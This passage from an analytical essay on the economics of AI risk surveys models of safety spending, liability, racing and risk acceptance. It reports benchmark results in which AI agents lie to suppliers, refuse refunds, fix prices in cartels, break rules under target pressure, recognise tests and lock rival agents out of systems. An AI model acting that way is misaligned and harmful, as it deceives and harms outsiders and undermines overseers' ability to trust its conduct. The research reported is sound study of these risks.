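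Jones's planner decides for all of humanity, so the model has no outsiders. It does show why people would disagree about a release that exposes all of them. With gamma at 2, Jones's formula implies that a person with average American consumption would accept an annual risk of up to 1.7% in exchange for 10% growth. Somebody with half that consumption would accept 4%, and somebody with twice as much only 0.8%. A person who expected no share of the growth would accept no risk at all. (Surveys and experiments, which come later, measure what people actually say and do.)

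### What reducing the risk is worth

If AI development will continue regardless, a more practical question is how much to spend on making it safer. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) builds on this calculation. In its baseline case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

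Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the main inputs from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they aren't the probability that spending nothing is right. The calculation counts only people now alive. Giving the same weight to one future generation of equal size raises the best level of spending in the baseline case from 15.8% to 29.5% of output.

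Economists have studied the value of a life for decades, but nobody knows how much an extra billion dollars of safety research would change the risk of extinction. In Jones's model, the optimal amount of spending is zero if spending is one-fifth as effective as the baseline assumes.

At the same $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $34 trillion to 340 million Americans. A firm that would lose $500 billion would pay only $5 billion to remove that risk, or about one part in 7,000 of its value to the public. The $100 trillion in the opening example is also small compared with the value of American lives alone, which is about $3,400 trillion. A society that would lose that much for a gain of $2 trillion should accept a risk of only 0.06%. Jones's limits are higher mainly because the gain is also much larger, with rapid growth that lasts indefinitely.

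### Waiting when damage is permanent

A society that is unsure about a risk may be able to learn more before committing itself. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful, and the harm would appear at an unknown date. If it does appear, some sectors can switch back, but others are stuck with the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to give up language models even after finding that they harm learning.

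Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In one numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and a disaster that is going to happen takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years the probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. A sector should switch to the new technology when the extra output exceeds the expected cost of getting stuck with it. Sectors where damage would be small should therefore switch first, and adoption speeds up as confidence grows.

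In the example, half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2% a year. If the new one grows by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years, and if it grows by 3.8%, almost 60. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because the damage grows with the technology's capability, and because rapid growth makes the far future more valuable compared with a few lost years now. The second reason applies only when the damage is large. If the damage is smaller than the sector's output, adoption should be faster when growth is faster.

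Private firms follow the same rule but count only the damage they would bear themselves, so they switch too early. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by setting a firm's own damage at the square root of society's, so that where society faces damage of four times a sector's output, firms count only twice the output. By the time society should have adopted the technology in a quarter of sectors, firms have already adopted it in three quarters. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. A social media company could be among the first to use AI that spreads disinformation, because the company profits while democracy suffers most of the damage.

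Barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until more is known can correct the order in which sectors adopt it, while a uniform tax can only delay adoption everywhere. The assumed growth rates have some basis in economic forecasts, but Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI researchers about existential risk, and they assumed the size and permanence of the damage. The figures of 40 and 60 years illustrate the mechanism and shouldn't guide a timetable.

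### When learning requires use

Delay is useful in that model because the passage of time reveals whether the technology is dangerous, even if nobody uses it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers the case where people discover harm only by using the technology. Laboratory tests may show whether a program makes errors, but they can't easily show how a new social media algorithm will change the behaviour of millions of people.

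The table uses Gans's two-period model with invented numbers to show how much of the economy should use an AI system in the first period. Full use of the system brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and if the system is harmful, it also does damage of 4. The more of the economy uses it in the first period, the more likely people are to discover any harm before the second.

| Chance that the system is harmful | Nothing can be learned | Learning through use, reversible | Learning through use, irreversible |
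|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a 30% chance of harm, full use loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But there is a 70% chance that the system proves harmless and brings a benefit of 1 in the second period, so trying it is worthwhile if society can withdraw it later. If society can't withdraw it, the system should stay off the market. Irreversibility slows adoption even at a 20% chance of harm, where the system looks worthwhile from the start.

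Gans considers harms that a society can survive and respond to, such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyber attacks. For these, the argument for learning through use instead of waiting is good, though outsiders bear part of the harm while the developer receives the revenue. The argument fails for extinction, because the first clear evidence of harm would arrive too late to use. Some systems fall in between, causing small accidents before large ones. For those, the argument depends on somebody detecting the small accidents and being able to withdraw the system.

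Quiet years may also be less informative than either model assumes. *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) models people who judge the risk of AI failure by how often they have seen it fail. During a quiet period they rely on AI more and practise their own skills less, so fewer of them can catch its errors, and the actual risk rises while the perceived risk falls. Meng notes that people who understood the whole process would not make this mistake, so the result depends on how people really form beliefs about rare failures.

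### Why charging for the harm may not be enough

A company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes may still take too much risk if it thinks harm is unlikely. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer that is more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose a release would bring $30 million in benefits, all to the developer, and might do $1 billion of harm to outsiders. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 5% and expects a loss of $50 million. The developer puts it at 1%, expects to pay $10 million in damages, and releases. Its share of harm borne is 1, since it would pay for all the harm, but it behaves like a company that accepts the regulator's estimate and has a share of 0.2.

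A tax before release could reflect the regulator's estimate instead. Guerreiro and colleagues show that such a tax can produce the best outcome if the regulator also knows the developer's beliefs, which affect how much the developer tests and how seriously it takes its own exposure to the harm. The regulator can't rely on developers to report those beliefs truthfully, since they would pay less tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

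Limited liability makes the problem worse, because charges after the event can't cover the largest harms. Charges before release work better, since they depend on expected harm and come due while the company can still pay. In the opening example, a $40 billion fee would reduce the first firm's gain to $10 billion and the risk it accepts from 10% to 2%, without the need to collect $100 trillion. But setting the fee correctly requires knowing all four dollar figures, which were invented for the example. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, even charges before release lead to the wrong amount of early testing when liability is limited.

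Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles recommend that a regulator first decide whether a system needs a trial with a limited number of users, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it. In their model, this gives the best possible outcome whatever the developer believes. In an earlier version of the paper (2023), neither testing nor approval was enough on its own, and mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome. The change suggests that the ranking of policies depends on the details of the model, though both versions support testing.

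The recommendation also judges the outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the optimistic developer in the example is right about the 1%, liability would lead to a worthwhile release that the regulator would block. Nobody knows whether developers or regulators estimate catastrophic risk more accurately. The trial is useful only if a small release can reveal the danger and be reversed. When release is irreversible, the regulator in the model can only permit or prohibit it.

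Taxes may still have a supporting role. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) argue that taxes could pay for the inspectors and tests that approval requires. Governments can tax an AI company's electricity use because a meter records it, but they have no comparable measure of the chance of catastrophe.

### Racing with rivals

A rival can raise the risk that a firm accepts even if nothing else changes. Suppose only the first release of a new system is profitable, and only that release carries a risk of disaster. Without a rival, the firm that would earn $50 billion accepts a risk of up to 10%. Now suppose a rival is about to release a system with a 15% chance of a disaster that would destroy both firms. If the firm holds back, it gives up the $50 billion and still faces the 15% risk. It will therefore accept a risk of up to 25% to release first. If the rival reasons in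 the same way, it will accept up to 35% to beat a release that carries a 25% risk.

If the only choice is between the two releases, a firm with a 12% risk does some good by beating a rival with a 15% risk. But both risks are far above the 2% that society should accept, so an agreement to wait could do much more good than a win by the safer firm.

The best-known model of such a race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest combination of skill and speed wins, and the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety. The table shows the average chance of disaster calculated from the model's formulas, assuming that full safety reduces a team's speed by an amount equal to half the possible range of skill and that each team considers losing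 to a rival as bad as disaster.

| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's skill, including their own | Each team knows only its own skill | All teams know everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous because each team has a smaller chance of winning safely. Making everyone's skill public also adds danger, because a team with a narrow lead then has to give up almost all safety to stop the second team from overtaking it. A team with a very large lead can be fully safe, but safety can't rise beyond that, so close races raise the average danger more than one-sided races lower it.

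Attitudes to losing matter as much as the number of rivals. If a safe victory by another team is half as good as winning, the danger with five uninformed teams falls from 60% to 20%. Competition doesn't reduce safety when skill matters so much more than speed that cutting corners rarely changes the winner. If teams feel very little hostility toward each other and each knows its own skill, adding teams can make the outcome safer, because the most skilled of many teams needs fewer shortcuts.

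In that model the team that falls behind never causes the disaster, because it never wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, considers races between states that face a trade-off between safety and performance. When luck plays a part, a trailing rival can add to the danger, as a simple contest with this trade-off shows. Suppose each side's chance of winning is proportional to its skill multiplied by the risk it takes, and winning is worth nothing if disaster follows. Two equal rivals each accept a 33% chance of disaster. If one is far enough ahead to win nine times in ten, it accepts only 9%, while the trailing side accepts 47%. The overall danger is then 13%, lower than in the close race, but more than a third of it comes from the side that usually loses.

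The same contest gives reason to doubt that safety research alone is enough. If a discovery halves the danger of every shortcut, both sides take twice as many shortcuts, and the risk of disaster between equal rivals stays at 33%. The full offset is specific to this example, but rivals will probably offset some of the safety gain wherever they can trade it for speed.

These teams already lose everything they value in a disaster, so liability for harm to outsiders would give them little extra reason to be careful. Changing the prize, slowing every rival at once or making defeat less bad for the losers would do more. How much more depends on how hostile the rivals are to each other and how much skill matters, and nobody has measured either for AI developers.

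Competition can also increase spending on safety, as it did among the travel agencies in Tsoy's model. This depends on accidents happening often enough to affect which company does well, so a company gains no advantage from being more careful about a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

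## Tests of whether AI agents harm outsiders to reach a goal

How much care a company needs to take depends on what its agents do when nobody restrains them. Researchers study this by giving an agent a simulated task that it can finish in a way that harms someone else. The victims are fictional, so in most of these tests nobody pays damages and no customer leaves. The results therefore show how agents behave when the company bears almost none of the harm, but not how much of the harm it would prevent if it had to pay.

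### Harm in the course of an ordinary task

*Just Do It!?* (2025) defines "blind goal-directedness" as pursuing a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or reliable. The study tested nine leading models on 90 tasks on a simulated computer and found this behaviour in about 81% of cases on average. That figure doesn't measure harm to outsiders. Some tasks were harmful only in a context that the agent had to notice, but others were ambiguous, contradictory or impossible, and an agent that guesses wrongly about an ambiguous request mostly hurts its own user.

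Telling the agents to consider the context or reflect before acting helped only a little. Smaller models looked safer only because they were less capable. More capable agents could therefore do more harm even if they attempt harmful actions no more often.

*SEAM* (2026) tests whether agents notice hazards that become apparent only when two harmless facts are combined, including allergies, medication interactions and dangers to children. For example, an agent ordering lunch might read about a guest's nut allergy in an email and then pick a dish with nuts on a restaurant's website. Agents refused when the instruction stated the harm, but went ahead when the only signs of it were on the screen. Customers seldom mention a danger to somebody else, often because they don't know about it, so tests that state the harm in the instruction probably make agents look safer than they are.

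Harm to outsiders can also go unnoticed because the task succeeds. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls this "harmful success" and tests for it in coding agents, which can finish the requested job while deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. Most earlier tests recorded whether harm occurred without checking whether the agent had done what the user asked. When the software works, the customer has no reason to look for damage elsewhere, so neither complaints nor lost sales will push the developer to prevent it.

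Researchers also have to decide which harmful actions count. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) excludes cases where the instruction asked for the harm or left no reasonable way to avoid it. It then uses the agent's written reasoning to separate harm the agent planned from mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button, though that reasoning can leave out part of what led to an action. More capable models should make fewer mistakes but may still cause planned harm. The distinction is useful to developers, but the victim loses as much either way, so a count of planned harm alone will understate the total harm to outsiders.

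*HarvestBench* (2026) comes closest to measuring care in the economic sense. An agent doing a job can avoid killing animals only by using more fuel. Neither the task nor the scoring mentions the animals, so any extra fuel the agent uses to spare them is unrewarded care for victims who can't complain or sue. A similar test with human victims could show how much a model's training protects outsiders before the law adds any protection.

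### Pressure to hit a target

Companies often give agents numerical targets. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) built 40 workplace scenarios in which such a target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety rule. Each scenario has one version in which the instructions directly demand the outcome, and another in which the agent is only under pressure to perform well and would have to come up with any violation itself. For instance, a delivery agent could be told to report 98% of parcels as on time, or told only that a bonus depends on punctuality.

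The 12 models broke the rules in 0.0% to 62.8% of cases, and most did so in at least 25%. The model at 0.0% shows that an agent can face this pressure without breaking the rules. A developer whose model breaks them in 40% of cases can't claim that nobody knows how to do better, though the safest model might be less useful in other ways. The comparison between models could matter to a court deciding what counts as reasonable care. Some violations, such as ignoring a safety rule, hurt outsiders, but others mainly deceive the agent's own employer, so the rates don't measure harm to third parties.

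Li and colleagues chose scenarios where breaking a rule helps the agent, and nobody knows how common such situations are in real work. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 25% of them. If one real task in 1,000 involves such a situation, the agent would break a rule 250,000 times in a billion tasks. If only one task in a million does, it would do so 250 times. The test provides the 25% figure but not the frequency of these situations, which has a much larger effect on the total harm.

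Losing money is another form of pressure. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) had agents run small businesses in a simulated economy. Many went bankrupt, often after ordinary coordination failures between agents. Financial distress could change which tools the agents chose and how often, and some of the available options for escaping it were harmful, such as dealing on the dark web. The experiments included 58 runs and about 53,000 decisions, and the team repeated them in December 2026 with 16 newer models.

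The researchers supplied the harmful tools, so the experiment can't show how often an agent would look for them on its own. But the pressure it simulates would be greatest in businesses close to bankruptcy, which could pay little of any damages a court awarded against them.

### Competing for customers and votes

A company can also make an agent harmful by training it to win. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to do better with simulated audiences when competing on sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The percentages below are changes relative to the models before this training.

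| Setting | Gain from training | Change in content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger share of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models became less honest even though they were instructed to stay truthful. The training rewarded whatever the audience preferred, including some false claims. This fits Christiano's worry about measurable aims.

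The largest increase, 188.6%, means almost three times as much disinformation, but that could be a rise from 1% of posts to 3% or from 20% to 58%. Populist rhetoric isn't clearly a harm. The audiences were simulated, and real buyers might punish a false claim once the product arrives. That check is much weaker in the other two settings. A misled voter helps choose a government for everyone, and, as Weil concedes, no individual would have the right to sue over election interference.

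Buyers misled by an AI-written advertisement are customers of the seller but outsiders to the AI service. They bear the loss first. The seller then bears part of it through refunds and lost repeat business, and the model's developer bears a smaller part.

### Lies to suppliers and refused refunds

In El and Zou's experiment, the training created the incentive, but a plain instruction to make money can have similar effects. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco to run for a year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Its instructions include the sentence "You will be judged solely on your bank account balance". Suppliers may try to cheat it, and unhappy customers may demand costly refunds. In a second version, the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location.

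Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how three models treated the people they dealt with. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. It told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discount it had sought but not received, and the supplier matched that price. On a thousand sodas, the lie would save the machine's owner up to $350 at the supplier's expense. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. This rule excludes honest errors but probably misses some lies.

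The table compares conduct with earnings in the solo runs. Its entry on Claude Opus 5's conduct comes from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct towards suppliers and customers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
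| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, ignored refund requests |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted prices that matched reality |

The highest earner never lied, so a model doesn't need to deceive suppliers to do well. But honesty doesn't guarantee good results. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found no deception by Claude Opus 4.8, which did much worse than earlier Opus models, partly because it fell for dishonest suppliers. There are too few models to tell whether honesty reduces earnings, but the scores are evidence against the idea that good conduct always requires giving up capability.

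The agents faced almost no consequences for lying in these runs. A real supplier might discover that a quote was false and raise its prices, and a customer might dispute a charge with a bank, so the business using the agent would bear a larger share of the harm in practice than in the simulation. Human buyers also bluff about rival offers, so suppliers would lose some money this way even without AI. The tests measure how the agents behave but don't show how much worse off suppliers would be than they are now.

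Models may also recognise the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a later Andon Labs post, Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the research paper behind the benchmark, including how it models demand. The model assumed that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were exam questions. It also placed small orders, bargained weakly and finished twelfth.

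A model that recognises that it is being tested might behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it concludes that the suppliers aren't real. A lie it tells in a simulation may therefore not be one it would tell a person. Good behaviour may also not carry over to real use if the model has learned what examiners look for. Researchers can reduce the problem by making simulations more realistic, but they can't remove it while descriptions of the tests remain public.

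### Agents that get in each other's way

Agents can also harm outsiders without any temptation to cheat, because two customers want incompatible things. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which researchers gave three copies of a Claude model access to the same computer system. According to Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026), each copy had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Only one version could end up in use.

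When its work disappeared, each agent concluded that somebody was sabotaging it. The agents shut down each other's programs and in some runs locked each other out of the system. 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026) quotes one model's reasoning that removing the others' access would be aggressive and might harm real colleagues, but that otherwise all three would keep overwriting each other forever. The researchers ran the experiment 120 times with each model. In 98% of the Claude Mythos 5 runs, the agents reached a truce, cleaned up, apologised and asked a human to step in.

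The truce rate is encouraging, but it doesn't count the damage done before the truce. 冷眸 (2026), in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese summary of the same research, draws attention to the order in which abilities improve. Agents that are better at taking actions can close accounts and stop programs before they have worked out why their own work keeps vanishing. If their skill at resolving conflicts improves more slowly than their ability to act, more capable agents may do more damage for a while.

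In this experiment, the people who assigned the tasks could have taken the easiest precaution, which was to tell the agents about each other. If one company owned all three agents, it would bear the whole loss, so it would have good reason to tell them. If the agents worked for three companies on a shared platform, each company would lose only its own work and might not know the others were there.

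Agents can also cause harm by cooperating. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) examines agents that do each other favours, such as changing a resource they control because another agent wants it changed. The favour can bypass a check that somebody else relies on. The researchers used a GPT model to compare instructions meant to prevent this. Telling agents to send requests only to administrators left the harm rate roughly unchanged, at about 45%. The agents that needed something obeyed, but the agents that controlled the resources still acted on requests they saw in a shared channel. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required ended the favours, and the agents still completed all of their tasks. Removing the channel reduced the harm rate only to 33%.

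The successful instruction did not reduce the number of tasks completed, so on these figures even a company that bears a tiny share of the harm has reason to adopt it. It limits what the agent may edit, which is much easier to follow and to check than "stay truthful" or "consider the context", the instructions that did little in the other experiments. Those leave the agent to judge what they require in each case. Such a limit won't help where the task itself requires dealing with outsiders, as negotiation does.

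### Higher prices without a broken rule

An agent that sets prices can hurt people by keeping prices high, even if it never lies or touches their property. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models, which need only written instructions, set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Nobody told the agents to collude, but they quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level. Economists had seen similar results with older pricing programs. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains that those programs were less of a practical threat because they often needed long training and rivals could exploit them.

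Small changes in those instructions had large effects. Prices were lower when the instructions included a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually sells more units, though they stayed above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues also found that concern about starting a price war helped keep prices up. If each agent expects its rival to match any price cut, neither sees a reason to cut, and both can charge more without communicating.

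To see who loses, suppose a bottle of water costs $1 to supply, and 100 passers-by value it at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $5.

| Price | Bottles sold | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 (full competition) | 80 | $0 | $160 |
| $3 (the most profitable price for the sellers together) | 40 | $80 | $40 |

The higher price costs buyers $120. Sellers receive $80 of that, and the other $40 is lost because 40 people go without water they would have bought at $1. In the earlier examples, harm to outsiders was a by-product that a company could reduce by spending money on care, but here the harm is the source of the profit. Of these two prices, the lower one would be better for sellers only if they had to bear at least two-thirds of the buyers' loss.

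Later experiments found similar behaviour in other settings. Fish and colleagues extended their results to auctions. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), firms sold several products and chose how much of each to supply, but not the price. Without being told to, the agents divided the products between them, so that each faced less competition. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, according to 冷眸, agents colluded through public signals alone. All of these results come from small artificial markets. Real markets have new entrants, buyers who can wait, and sellers whose costs differ, any of which could make high prices harder to sustain.

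In the Vending-Bench Arena, models could email each other, and some made explicit price-fixing agreements. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude had formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 for Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 also had 12 runs, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Claude Opus 5 later proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part.

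The change between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 suggests that developers can stop their models from explicitly fixing prices when they try. Opus 5.5 also earned less, but the end of price-fixing can't explain its lower balance in solo runs, where it had no rivals to collude with.

In these games, an agent that breaks a price-fixing agreement deceives its rivals but gives customers a lower price. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Kimi K3. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Training agents to keep every promise could therefore make cartels more stable, unless the agents also learn not to join them.

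### Penalties for side effects

Before language models could run a business, researchers tried to restrain agents by adding a penalty to their goal for side effects, meaning changes to the world that the task didn't require. The agent would maximise R − βD, where R is its reward, D measures the side effects and β sets how heavily they count. In relative reachability, proposed by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues in 2018, D is the share of possible situations that the agent's action puts out of reach. If removing a stranger from a waitlist earns the agent a reward of 1 and puts a fifth of those situations out of reach, the agent will refrain only if β is above 5. Attainable utility preservation, developed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, instead measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals.

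Both methods need a baseline to measure the agent's changes against. If the baseline is the world at the start, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. If it is the world as it would have been without the agent, the agent may undo its own good work. For example, an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt could collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, since the vase would have broken without the agent. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids this problem but can miss damage that appears later.

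Neither measure distinguishes harm from other changes. Sending an email can't be undone, so a heavy penalty for permanent changes would block useful work along with harmful acts. The second measure can also miss harm to outsiders, because cancelling a stranger's booking can ruin the stranger's plans while leaving the agent's own abilities almost unchanged.

Turner and colleagues reported in 2020 that their penalty reduced side effects in SafeLife, a game in which an agent can destroy patterns of cells while doing its task. The idea has had less influence on language-model agents, which can face more situations than anyone could list. Developers rely more on training models to follow human judgments of good conduct and on limiting what agents can access. The instruction to edit only what the task requires is a crude version of the same idea. It specifies the few things an agent may change,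 which is much easier than measuring the agent's effect on everything else.

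## What buyers and the public accept: surveys, choices and experiments with people

Strangers are better off when an agent edits only what its task requires, but companies have more reason to sell such an agent if customers want it. Researchers learn what risks people accept from their behaviour, such as taking a dangerous job or paying extra for a safer car, or from their answers to questions. Behaviour has real consequences for the person choosing, but it also depends on what was on sale and what people knew at the time. Questionnaires let researchers ask about risks in products that nobody sells, but respondents can give generous answers without having to act on them.

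### The price of a risk taken for pay

Economists often use wages to measure the risks people accept. Suppose 10,000 people do a job that kills one of them in an average year, and each earns $1,000 more than they would in similar but safe work. Together they receive an extra $10 million for a risk that adds up to one death, and economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. It scales up what each worker accepted, $1,000 for a one in 10,000 chance of dying, and is not a price at which anyone agreed to die. The $10 million figure matches the value that American regulators use and that Jones applied to extinction.

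Otway and Cohen (1975) point out in *Revealed Preferences* that only the extra pay for danger counts, because workers in safe jobs also get a wage. *Revealed Preferences* estimates that American coal miners earned about $2.00 an hour for the work itself in 1967, and guides to setting industrial wages attributed at most 10% of pay to hazard. If each worker in the example earned $61,000 and an analyst wrongly treated all of it as payment for danger, the value of a life would come out at $610 million.

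The extra pay that workers get for taking risks is hard to measure. Larger coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones and had fewer accidents, so a simple comparison would imply that miners gave up pay to face more danger. Other differences between the mines must explain this pattern, and an economist has to allow for them before attributing any pay to risk.

Even a perfect estimate describes only people who took the offer. Workers who think $1,000 is too little can stay away, so those who take the job tend to be the people who mind the risk least or need the money most. A stranger harmed by somebody else's AI agent gets no offer to accept or refuse.

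Governments still need some figure for policies that affect everyone. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* sets out the standard approach of adding up what everyone affected would pay for a safety programme. It imagines a ballot on which each household writes the most it would pay for its own safety and that of the people it cares about. Unlike a market, the ballot includes outsiders. But it measures what they would pay to be safer, as if somebody already had the right to endanger them. A person with $20,000 can pay at most $20,000 to escape a large risk, yet might refuse $200,000 to accept it. A company charged $10 million for each expected death might therefore pay the price that regulators consider correct while exposing people to risks they would never have agreed to.

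### Risks people choose and risks others impose

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from national accident records how much risk the public would accept. He compared the risk of death from various activities with their monetary benefits, and separated voluntary activities from those that people can't easily avoid. For a similar benefit, the voluntary risks were about 1,000 times greater. If the same ratio applied to AI agents, a user who would run a one in 1,000 risk for some benefit would accept only a one in a million risk from a stranger's agent for a similar benefit.

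Otway and Cohen repeated the analysis with Starr's own data and found that the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk was not stable. Only four points supported the line for involuntary risks: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position was arbitrary. Without it, the best-fitting line had involuntary risk rising with roughly the sixth power of the benefit, and voluntary risk with the power 1.8. On those curves, doubling the benefit changes the ratio about 18-fold, and the curves cross at some level of benefit. Otway and Cohen didn't trust their own curves either, because moving a single point could change them greatly.

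The benefits were also uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen used the utility industry's output and estimated about $100. They accepted that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk probably affect what people will tolerate, but considered any particular ratio speculative.

The main problem is that accident records show which risks people lived with, but not whether they agreed to them. A better dataset would not have solved this. Starr counted about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station and used conventional power as a standard for judging nuclear plants. The people who died may have had no influence over how safe the station was. If AI agents harmed strangers for a decade and nobody stopped them, the same method would count that harm as accepted.

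In the 1970s, psychologists asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say what level of risk would be acceptable. The members generally considered existing risks too high. The risks they perceived had little systematic relationship with the benefits, but they accepted higher risks for greater benefits. This is evidence against Starr's assumption that society had already made the right trades between risk and benefit. It is a weaker guide to how much risk Americans would accept, because the sample was small and far from typical of the public.

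Asking people how much protection they want can also give biased answers. *Risk within Reason* warns that people who bear a risk but none of the cost of reducing it are likely to demand extravagant protection. In the invented booking service, human approval of every booking cost more than the harm it prevented. Outsiders would still vote for it, because they would get the protection and pay nothing. If customers had to pay for testing and cared only about themselves, they would vote against even the testing that is worth its cost. Neither group's vote would give the socially optimal level of restraint.

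### The seat belts that Ford sold

People who argue that buyers don't want safety often mention Ford's 1956 models. The claim that only 2% of buyers took a $27 seat-belt option still circulates, but the figure is probably wrong, or describes something narrower. The price list in *1956 Ford & Meteor Brochures Facts Stats Archives* shows that $27 bought two front belts, a padded instrument panel and padded sun visors. The padding alone cost $18, and a buyer could order a single belt kit for $5.

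*Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, found that one in seven buyers ordered belts, far more than Ford had expected. Ford sold about 1.67 million cars that year, so one in seven is roughly 238,000 cars, while 2% is 33,000. According to another account, Ford reported a few months into the model year that 20% of buyers were ordering belts from the factory and 10% from dealers. The 2% figure might be the share who chose the full $27 package, or it might come from confusing Ford with Nash, which put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and reported that customers had used only 1,000 of them after a year.

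Ford dropped its safety advertising within months. The museum The Henry Ford notes in *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* that many in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell. The sales figures are poor evidence for that. Ford's sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6%, and Ford's share of the market rose slightly. Some Ford officials believed that the campaign had sold about 200,000 extra cars, but nobody can know what Ford would have sold without it. Ronan also reports that General Motors, which had opposed belts, began offering them after Ford's advertisements appeared, so competition did spread a safety feature once one company promoted it.

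Many car buyers didn't understand the benefit of seat belts. People commonly believed that a passenger was safer when thrown clear of a crash, although crash research had found that ejection more than doubled the risk of serious injury. Buyers who wanted belts could not easily judge their quality. Early in 1956 the testing organisation Consumers Union bought 39 brands, and two-thirds failed to meet minimum standards. Buyers of AI agents have similar difficulty judging what they are offered.

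Even on the higher figures, most buyers declined a cheap device that could save their own lives. Every item in Ford's safety package, including the padded dashboard, protected people inside the car rather than pedestrians. The advertisements that replaced the campaign promoted styling, horsepower and speed. This history gives some support to the idea that companies can sell safety to buyers, but it includes no test of whether buyers would pay to protect other people.

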